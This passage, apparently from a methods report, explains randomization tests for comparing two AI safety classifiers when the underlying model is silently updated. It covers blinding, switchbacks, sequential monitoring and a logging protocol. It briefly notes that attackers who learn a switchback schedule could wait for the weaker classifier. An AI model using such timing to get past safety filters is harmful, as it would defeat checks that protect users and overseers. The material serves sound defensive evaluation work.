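An announced date clearly qualifies. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek announced that requests to its V4 Pro endpoint would go to a smaller model from noon Beijing time on September 14, 2026. The endpoint's name stayed the same, but a customer who read the announcement could divide its data at that hour.

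Probe prompts qualify if the company sends them separately from the experiment, because the coin flips then do not affect the responses. If each arm has its own access key, the company should probe both keys, which can also show whether an update reached only one arm. The exception is an update that the provider made in response to events in one arm, because its date depends on the assignment no matter how the company detects it.

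The company can even date the update from the experiment's own outcomes, provided the arm labels stay hidden. Under the sharp null, every outcome would have been the same with any other assignment, so a date calculated from the outcomes alone would have been the same too. In the earlier eight-request example, the scores in order of arrival were 1, 3, 2, 4, 11, 13, 12 and 14. The company can see without the arm labels that the largest jump comes after the fourth request. Stratifying there gives the same p-value as before, 1/36.

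*Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* (Posch and Proschan, 2012) makes this argument for clinical trials in general. Researchers may change the outcome, the population or the test statistic partway through a trial, even if they had not planned to. A permutation test remains valid if they base the change on data that combine both arms and are independent of the assignment. In one example, too few patients have a large rise in blood pressure for any test to reach significance. The researchers may switch to counting smaller rises if they have not seen which arm the patients were in.

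### Dates chosen by comparing the arms

The argument fails if the analyst picks the date that makes the arms look most different. Suppose the classifiers are identical and an experiment has 20 harmful answers, each equally likely to be in either arm. The analyst tries every date, looking for one after which arm B did significantly worse, and discards the earlier data. The analyst can find a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less in 9.9% of experiments. This is the same figure as for the employee who complained as soon as arm B was far enough behind, because a series of fair coin flips has the same probabilities when read backward. With the running example's 120 harmful answers, the analyst would have more dates to try and would succeed more often.

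The analyst can correct this by repeating the search in every redraw, as with any choice among several statistics. The valid p-value is the share of redraws in which the smallest p-value over all dates is no larger than the smallest one observed. Suppose the last five harmful answers were all in arm B, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, the smallest for any date. In 6.9% of all possible lists, at least one date gives a p-value of 1/32 or less, so the valid p-value is 0.069. A rejection would show that the arm affected some outcome, but not that the model changed on the chosen date.

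Searching through other features of the analysis is just as risky. *Changes to aspects of ongoing randomised controlled trials with fixed designs* describes 100,000 simulated trials with no treatment effect, based on a heart disease trial with 9,014 patients. Reporting the smallest p-value from 72 reasonable analyses gave a false rejection rate of 23.0%. Switching to a different analysis at random kept the rate at 5.0%, but the switches used none of the trial's data, so they don't test dates estimated from pooled outcomes. For those dates, the company has to rely on the argument by Posch and Proschan.

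### What pooled data can reveal

Hiding the labels is not enough if other data reveal them. Posch and Proschan imagine a researcher whose "blinded" data include the level of the study drug in each patient's blood. The researcher can tell who received the drug and pick whichever outcome makes it look best. Similarly, if the company's log includes each classifier's refusal message or response time, an analyst who reads it can work out which arm each entry belongs to and choose a date that favors one classifier.

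The test is then still valid for the broader null hypothesis that the treatment affects none of the data the researcher examined. But rejecting that hypothesis is useless, since a drug is already known to affect its own level in the blood. The company should therefore estimate the date from as few variables as possible, ideally the harm grades and arrival times alone. Missing grades also count as data, because if one classifier blocks more answers and the grader skips blocked ones, the pattern of missing grades carries information about the arms.

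The number of requests in each arm can also help an analyst infer from the pooled scores which arm has the higher mean. In the eight-request example, if arm B had received one early request and three late ones instead of two of each, an analyst who knew these counts could tell that arm B had the higher mean. For this situation, Posch and Proschan recommend the stratified test described earlier, which keeps the arm sizes fixed before and after the change. This is enough if the analyst sees the counts at a single date, but an analyst who saw them after every request could reconstruct every label.

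Posch and Proschan also warn that switching to a permutation test only when it helps can raise the error rate if the original plan was a different test, though very little in a large trial. They add that a valid p-value does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of the effect, because nobody can correct for changes that might have been made if the data had been different. They would reserve unplanned changes for cases of real need. A company that expects silent updates has less excuse for them, since it can write down its rule for estimating an update's date before the experiment starts.

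Pooled outcomes also give weaker support than probes for a claim about one version of the model. If the classifiers differed with the old model, the assignment influenced the early outcomes and so may have influenced the estimated date. If that date is too early, the supposed new period will include requests that the old model answered, and the difference between the classifiers on those requests could cause the rejection. A date estimated from probes can also be too early, but the assignment does not influence it.

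### Late, gradual and missed detections

A wrong update date matters more if the company discards the requests after it than if it stratifies there. Suppose the update came after request 1,000 but the company places it after request 1,100. Stratifying at request 1,100 still removes about 82% of the variance that the shift between the two models would otherwise add. But if the company discards the later requests to estimate the effect with the old model, 100 of the requests it keeps used the new one. In the reversal, where B was 3 points better before the update and 3 points worse after it, the first 1,100 requests would give an average difference of about −2.5 points instead of −3. A date 100 requests too early would lose some data without causing this bias.

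Monitors tend to detect changes late, so a company should not treat the time of the alarm as the time of the change. It can instead search the probe responses for the point at which they changed, or exclude all requests between the last check that looked normal and the alarm. Both methods keep the randomization test valid because neither uses the arm assignments.

A gradual update has no single date. If the provider moves traffic to the new model between requests 800 and 1,200, the company can treat those 400 requests as a separate stratum and leave them out when it estimates the effect with either version. Partial changes are also harder to notice. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Their survey rule would probably have missed a fault of that size, because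 it flags a change when a border input's answers collapse to a single token, and 84% of the answers would have been normal.

If the monitor misses an update, the company will not know that its result describes a mixture of versions. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that the result applies to one version.

False alarms do little harm if the company only stratifies the data at them. Splitting 2,000 requests into two large periods unnecessarily hardly changes the precision, whereas discarding half of them raises the standard error by about 41%. Dozens of false alarms are worse, because they create short periods that may contain only one or two harmful answers, all in the same arm. If an endpoint is as unstable as DeepInfra's was in the test by Leshin and colleagues, the company would do better to analyze all the data together than to divide them at every alarm.

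## Designs and monitoring rules that limit the damage of an update

Before the experiment starts, the company can choose a design in which even an undetected update does little harm. It can also decide in advance how often to look at the results and what to do if it learns of an update.

### Running both arms at the same time

Assigning each request by a separate coin flip can leave the arms unequal in size. In the running example, the number of early requests in arm B has a standard deviation of about 16, so a split of 516 to 484 before the update would be unremarkable. If the company instead randomly assigns two requests from each successive group of four to each arm, the arm sizes never differ by more than two, whenever the update comes.

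This blocking also balances daily cycles and slow drift in the traffic between the arms. It takes little extra work, although the company's servers need a shared counter to track where each block begins. The last assignment in a block follows from the others, so an employee who can see the assignments and delay a request could steer it into a chosen arm. For the randomization test, the analyst has to redraw the order within each block from the six possible orders of two As and two Bs.

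Efron's biased coin is less predictable. *Sequential monitoring with conditional randomization tests* (Plamadeala and Rosenberger, 2012) describes it as a fair coin when the arms are equal in size and a coin that favors the smaller arm otherwise, for instance with probability 2/3. No assignment is certain, and the arms stay close in size. But the possible assignment lists are no longer equally likely, so the analyst must generate each redraw with the same biased coin.

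### One route to the model for both arms

Blocking cannot help if an update reaches only one arm. The best protection is to send both arms through the same cloud, endpoint and access key, with the same settings. This requires no change to the analysis, but it lets one arm affect the other more easily, through account-wide safeguards or shared rate limits. According to Bricken and colleagues, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 comes back as a refusal if the substitute model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. A classifier that lets more of the risky requests through to Anthropic could therefore use up the substitute's capacity for both arms.

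Requests with identical keys can still have different settings. Bricken and colleagues explain that every call has to request the substitute model because there is no account-wide switch for it, and that retry buttons and regenerated answers often build their own calls and omit the setting. Suppose classifier A blocks harmless requests more often and its users press "retry" more often. If the retry button omits the setting, arm A will collect extra refusals because of a bug in the company's software. Before assigning any traffic, the company should test every route by which a request can reach the model.

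### Pinning the version

Some providers offer dated snapshots, which are model versions whose names include a release date and whose weights are supposed to stay the same. Using a snapshot avoids the most obvious kind of update, a change of weights, but the provider can still change the hardware, the serving software or its own safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Providers also retire snapshots, so the company should check that the retirement date falls after the experiment ends.

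A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has much more control over updates. It can record a checksum of the weights file, fix the system prompt and serving software, and postpone every upgrade until the experiment is over. But it has to pay for the hardware and maintain the system. If it plans to use a rented model afterward, the experiment will also have tested the classifiers in front of a different model from the one it will use.

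In both cases the result applies to a version that the company will eventually stop using. Pinning is most useful when the company can keep using the pinned version for some time, or when it wants to compare the classifiers with everything else held constant. A company that always adopts the provider's latest model may learn more from an unpinned experiment with good records.

### Assigning requests or users

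Assigning whole users instead of single requests keeps most reactions to a block in one arm, but it costs precision. If each user sends r requests and the outcomes of one user's requests have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between the arms grows by a factor of about

1 + (r − 1)ρ.

With 200 users, ten requests each and a correlation of 0.1 between requests from the same user, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9, so 2,000 requests give about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The analyst must redraw each user's arm and move all ten requests together. Shuffling the requests separately would understate the noise, and a test at the 5% level would reject a true null about 15% of the time.

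An update common to all arms is no harder to handle when users are randomized than when requests are. Most users will have sent requests both before and after the update, and the analyst can compare the arms within each period while redrawing the assignments of whole users. Randomizing conversations is a reasonable compromise if users rarely retry a blocked request in a new conversation.

### Scoring the same traffic with both classifiers

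When both classifiers score every request, requests don't have to be split into separate arms. Suppose the classifiers score 2,000 requests and a grader decides which verdicts were correct. Both are right on 1,870 requests and both are wrong on 70. Of the remaining 60, only classifier A is right on 40 and only classifier B is right on 20.

The sign test uses only those 60 requests because the others do not favor either classifier. If each of the 60 were equally likely to favor A or B, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would be about 0.013, the exact two-sided p-value.

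The classifiers' error rates are 4.5% and 5.5%, and the paired comparison estimates the difference of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.39 points. With 1,000 requests in each of two separate arms, the standard error would be 0.97 points, and the company would need about 12,700 requests in total to match the precision of the paired comparison.

However, the p-value rests on a symmetry hypothesis, because chance did not decide which classifier would be right. The hypothesis is that each disagreement is equally likely to favor either classifier, independently of the others. Real traffic can easily violate independence. If one attacker sent nearly the same prompt 20 times and only A caught it, those 20 disagreements should count as one, which leaves a split of 21 to 20 and a p-value of 1. The company should therefore group near-duplicates or count each user once.

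Every update affects both classifiers at the same time, but it can still change which one is better. The 40 to 20 split might consist of 30 to 5 before the update and 10 to 15 after it, with p-values of about 0.00002 and 0.42. The company would then have strong evidence that A is better with the old model, but no evidence that it is better with the new one.

Like any shadow deployment, the design cannot show what users do after a block. If the active classifier stops a request before the model answers, there is also no answer for a second classifier to score.

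Shared scoring can be combined with random assignment by having the assigned classifier act on each request while the other only scores it. For the first message of a conversation, if both classifiers read only the request and reach the same verdict, the result is the same in either arm. The randomization test can leave those requests out, because the assignment doesn't affect which requests they are. In the running example, suppose the verdicts differed on the requests behind 40 of the 120 harmful answers, 32 in arm B and 8 in arm A, and the other 80 answers were split evenly between the arms. Leaving out those 80 lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.018 to about 0.00009.

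### Switchback designs

In a switchback, the company randomly chooses one classifier for each period and uses it for all traffic in that period. Ride-hailing companies test prices this way because a discount for some drivers or riders affects all the others in the same city. A switchback suits the classifier experiment when the arms would otherwise affect each other, for instance because the provider reacts to the account's traffic within minutes.

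The number of requests says little about the strength of a switchback, because the units are the periods. With k independent fair coin flips there are 2ᵏ possible lists, so the one-sided p-value cannot be below 1/2ᵏ. A two-sided test that treats a list and its reverse as equally extreme cannot go below twice that:

| Independently randomized periods | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
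|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Even these values require a suitable statistic. A common choice is the sum of the outcomes in B periods minus the sum in A periods, with each outcome divided by its assignment probability. Since counts of harmful answers are never negative, this statistic is always largest for the assignment list in which every period gets B, even if B is no worse. Subtracting the overall mean from every outcome before computing the statistic solves this problem.

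A single update can dominate such a small sample. Suppose the company divides its 2,000 requests into ten periods of 200, groups them into five pairs and flips a coin for the order within each pair. A period has 4 harmful answers under A and 6 under B with the old model, and 20 under A and 26 under B with the new one. The update comes after the fifth period, in the middle of the third pair. The other four pairs give differences (B minus A) of 2, 2, 6 and 6. If A went first in the third pair, its difference is 26 − 4 = 22, and the one-sided p-value for the sum of the five differences is 1/32, or 0.031. If B went first, the difference is 6 − 20 = −14, and the p-value is 16/32, or 0.5.

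The test is valid in both cases, but one coin flip has decided the result. Counting the pairs in which B did worse limits the damage. With B first, the p-value for that count is 6/32, or 0.19. If probe prompts show when the update happened, the company can drop the third pair, but the smallest possible p-value is then 1/16. A company that expects an update should therefore plan several more pairs than the minimum.

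### Carryover between periods

The effects of one period can last into the next. Conversations may stay with a substitute model, the provider may keep an account under stricter rules, and users may remember a wording that worked. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) assumes that an outcome cannot depend on future assignments and can depend on past ones for at most m time steps.

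More frequent coin flips give more independent assignments but fewer stretches long enough for old effects to fade. Bojinov and colleagues found that the design with the smallest worst-case variance flips a fair coin every m steps, where m is the length of the carryover, except that the first and last stretches last 2m steps. A 24-hour experiment with two hours of carryover would have ten flips, one at the start and then one every two hours from hour 4 to hour 20. Their exact test is the usual randomization test with redraws of the whole assignment path, and its sharp null also assumes no carryover effects. They provide a separate large-sample test for the average null.

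The company may care less about either null than about whether using B all the time would differ from using A all the time. That hypothesis leaves open what happens when the two alternate, so it does not determine the outcomes under every redraw. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, developed an exact test for it:

1. Before the experiment, divide the timeline into sections, each longer than m.
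2. Afterward, keep only the sections that used a single classifier throughout.
3. Ignore the first m steps of each, where earlier assignments may still have an effect.
4. Redraw the classifier for each remaining section as a whole, and leave everything else unchanged.

Liu and Zhong illustrate the test with 20 blocks of 1,000 ride requests and a carryover of 200 requests. Joining the blocks in pairs gives ten sections, each with an even chance of using one price throughout. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five such single-price sections, so it would have a 38% chance of being unable to reject the null hypothesis, whatever the outcomes. Because a block is longer than the carryover, each block can instead be its own section, which avoids this problem. The risk can be much higher when the carryover is longer than a block. With 300 blocks of 1,000 requests and a carryover of 5,000,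 Liu and Zhong calculate a 98% chance of having too few single-price sections.

Their paper also includes a test for carryover beyond a proposed m. They warn that a failure to reject does not show that m is long enough, and that their proofs do not cover choosing m and testing the classifiers on the same outcomes. An update can also lengthen the carryover. For example, if the new version starts keeping flagged conversations on the substitute model until they end, an m chosen for the old version may be too short. Attackers can also break the assumption about future assignments if they learn the schedule and wait for the weaker classifier, so the company should keep the schedule private.

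A company that can switch several customer accounts or regions independently gets many more coin flips. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the design to use a separate flip for each unit in each period, so ten accounts over ten periods give 100 flips. According to the paper, forcing equal numbers into each arm often lowers the variance when there are few units.

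Randomizing the date of a single switch from A to B gives much weaker protection against an update. *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (Chen and Liang, 2026) studies such designs in education, where pupils start a program on randomly chosen dates and never leave it. It shows that a random start date does not remove drift from a before-and-after comparison, because later sessions are compared with earlier ones whatever the date. Suppose an update after day 10 of a 20-day experiment raises the harm rate from 2% to 10%. If the company starts using B on any day from 6 to 16, two identical classifiers will appear to differ by between 5.3 and 8 percentage points. Chen and Liang instead weight the outcomes to compare treated and untreated outcomes in the same session, which removes the drift on average.

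### Looking at results before the end

A company testing safety classifiers has a good reason to check results early, since one arm may be letting through far more harm. But repeated testing raises the probability of a false positive. Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, simulated an analyst who runs a t-test at the 10% level after every new observation. By the 500th observation, about 70% of the experiments with no true effect had produced at least one false rejection.

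An update makes it tempting to test the results an extra time, which raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the company notices the update at request 1,000 and tests the results so far. If the difference is significant, it stops. Otherwise it argues that the new model justifies another 1,000 requests, and tests again at the end. With 20 harmful answers in the first half and 100 in the second, at least one of two exact tests at the 5% level wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about 7% of the time, compared with about 4% for each test alone.

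The error comes from looking at the results by arm. If the company had decided in advance to add 1,000 requests after any alarm from its probes, and tested only once at the end, the error rate would have stayed below 5%. Even a decision based on pooled results can distort an ordinary test. In *Trial, Interrupted*, Follmann gives the example of an analyst who does not know which patients are in which arm, computes the variance in several groups of patients and uses the smallest variance in a t-test. With 20 patients in four groups, the error rate at the 5% level is 14%. A permutation test corrects this if it repeats the choice for every redraw of the assignment.

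### Group-sequential randomization tests

A group-sequential test divides the permitted error among several looks. A spending function α*(t) sets how much of it the company may have used once it has a fraction t of the information. Plamadeala and Rosenberger use the example

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.96 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. It spends very little at first. The thresholds come from redraws:

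1. At the first look, redraw the assignments made so far and set the threshold so that a share α*(t₁) of the redraws exceeds it.
2. At the second look, redraw the longer list and discard the redraws that exceeded the first threshold. Set the second threshold so that a share (α*(t₂) − α*(t₁))/(1 − α*(t₁)) of the rest exceeds it.
3. Continue in the same way until the last look.

The test is of the sharp null, and its main conditions are a known assignment mechanism and a spending function fixed in advance. Plamadeala and Rosenberger found an error rate of 4.95% in a simulated trial of 350 patients, with analyses after 250, 300 and 350 patients.

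In the running example, if the company measures information by requests, a look at request 1,000 comes at t = 0.5 and may spend 0.0056 of the type I error. The company can stop at that look only if at least 17 of the first 20 harmful answers are in arm B. At the end, it needs at least 70 of the 120 harmful answers to be in arm B, the same threshold as without the early look, so the observed 72 is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

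The first half provides only a sixth of the information, measured by harmful answers, but the company could not have known this before the update. A poor guess at this share reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid, because the redraws use the actual outcomes and the total significance level used never exceeds 5%. The company can also add a look at the data after an alarm from its probes, as long as the results by arm did not prompt it.

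### Betting on the coin flips

Another kind of sequential test allows any number of looks at any time. Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, describes it as a game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1, sees the outcome of each request and then bets on its arm before learning it. If π is the probability that the request went to arm B, and the analyst puts a share λ of the wealth on B, the wealth is multiplied by

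- λ/π if the request was in arm B,
- (1 − λ)/(1 − π) if it was in arm A.

If the outcome contains no information about the arm, the average multiplier is π × λ/π + (1 − π) × (1 − λ)/(1 − π) = 1. No betting strategy then makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The company can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20, whatever its reasons for checking the results.

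The test requires knowing each request's assignment probability and choosing each bet without using the current request's arm. An update common to both arms does not invalidate it, because each new request is still randomized with the known probability. The test also remains valid when earlier requests influence later ones. In the earlier example of the employee whose complaint led to a patch, the betting test keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary test. This is because each bet concerns only whether a request's own arm affected its own outcome, given everything that happened before.

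This flexibility reduces power. Suppose the analyst in the running example bets only on harmful answers, each time putting 60% of the wealth on arm B and 40% on arm A. Each harmful answer in arm B then multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each one in arm A multiplies it by 0.8. After 72 in arm B and 48 in arm A, the wealth is 11.2. No other fixed split would have produced more, but this is still well short of 20. A single test at the end gives a p-value of 0.018 on the same data. In Zampieri's simulations, the betting test had 48% to 50% power in trials large enough to give an ordinary test 80%.

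*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compares a group-sequential rule with a betting rule in a trial with 20 planned looks at the data. The group-sequential rule detected the effect 86.1% of the time and the betting rule 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the betting rule did better. The paper recommends group-sequential methods when the schedule of looks is fixed, and betting when unplanned looks are likely. By that advice, a company that looks once a week would use a group-sequential method, and one with a live dashboard would use betting.

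Some anytime-valid tests have a different null hypothesis. For example, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) tests exchangeability, which a model update can violate even if the classifiers are identical, so the company should check that its software bets on the assignments.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 95%, are all correct at once, so the company can stop whenever it likes and report the latest one. Ham and colleagues base theirs on the random assignment alone. Each request contributes its outcome divided by the probability of its arm, with a plus sign in arm B and a minus sign in arm A. After t requests, the interval is the average of these contributions plus or minus

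(1/t) × √[ ((Sη² + 1)/η²) × ln((Sη² + 1)/α²) ],

where S is the sum of the squared contributions, α is 0.05 for 95% intervals and η is a positive number chosen in advance.

In the running example, each harmful answer contributes 2 or −2, so S is 480 and the estimate is 2.4 percentage points. The interval runs from −0.9 to 5.7 points, even with the η that makes it narrowest at request 2,000. The ordinary interval, for a company that looks at the data only once, was 0.3 to 4.5 points.

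The method assumes that the assignment probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and that the outcomes are bounded. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is less reliable when harmful answers are rare. Ham and colleagues also give an exact version that requires a known bound on the outcomes, which the company has when outcomes are 0 or 1. Neither version assumes that the distribution of outcomes stays the same over time, so a common update does not invalidate the guarantee.

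An update changes what the interval describes. The interval estimates the average effect of the current assignment over all requests so far, given the earlier assignments. If an update after request 1,000 reverses the difference between the classifiers from −3 points to +3, that average is −3 at request 1,000 and 0 at request 2,000. A company that stopped just before the update would have a correct interval for a model that was about to be replaced. The company can start a new confidence sequence after each alarm from its probes, allowing an error probability of 2.5% for the first sequence, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total stays below 5%.

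The method was developed partly to stop harmful experiments early. Ham and colleagues report that the method would have stopped a Netflix experiment with 30,000 people after the first 100.

### A short protocol

Before the first request, the company should write down:

1. The outcomes, including both delivered harm and blocked harmless requests, and whether it wants the effect with one version or with whatever the provider serves.
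2. The unit, the block size, the assignment probabilities and the program that makes the assignments.
3. The test statistic, the number of redraws and the random seed.
4. The dates of any early looks with their spending function, or the betting rule, and the names of those who may see results by arm.
5. The probes, what counts as an alarm, and what happens after one: stratify, add a fixed number of requests, or start a new confidence sequence.

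Someone who cannot see the outcomes should decide when an update took place. Follmann describes a similar arrangement in an HIV prevention trial with 3,200 women, where a committee defined the periods of COVID-19 disruption at each site without knowing how many infections had occurred since April 2020.

For each request, the log should contain:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Times of arrival and answer | Dividing the data at an update |
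| User, conversation and block | Redrawing the units that the company really randomized |
| Arm and assignment probability | Every randomization test |
| Cloud, endpoint and access key | Finding updates that reached only one arm |
| Requested model and reported model | Counting requests by version |
| Fallback flag | Finding answers from a substitute model |
| Both classifiers' scores and thresholds | The sign test, and changes in a classifier |
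| Refusal and its category | Separating the provider's blocks from the model's own refusals |
| Grade, and the grader's version | The outcome |

On Anthropic's service, the fallback flag should come from the usage record mentioned earlier. Bricken and colleagues note that a blocked request still returns the code for a successful call, so it won't appear in an error log.

The main analysis should keep every unit in its assigned arm and report the difference between arms with a confidence interval and a p-value, computed by redrawing the assignments with the same mechanism the experiment used. The company should then report the number of requests and the difference for each known version, the result of the sign test on shared traffic, and the date of every alarm. For a switchback experiment, Liu and Zhong also recommend reporting how many sections the test could use and how they were divided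 between the arms. If the company departed from its plan, it should say when, and whether anyone had already seen the results by arm.
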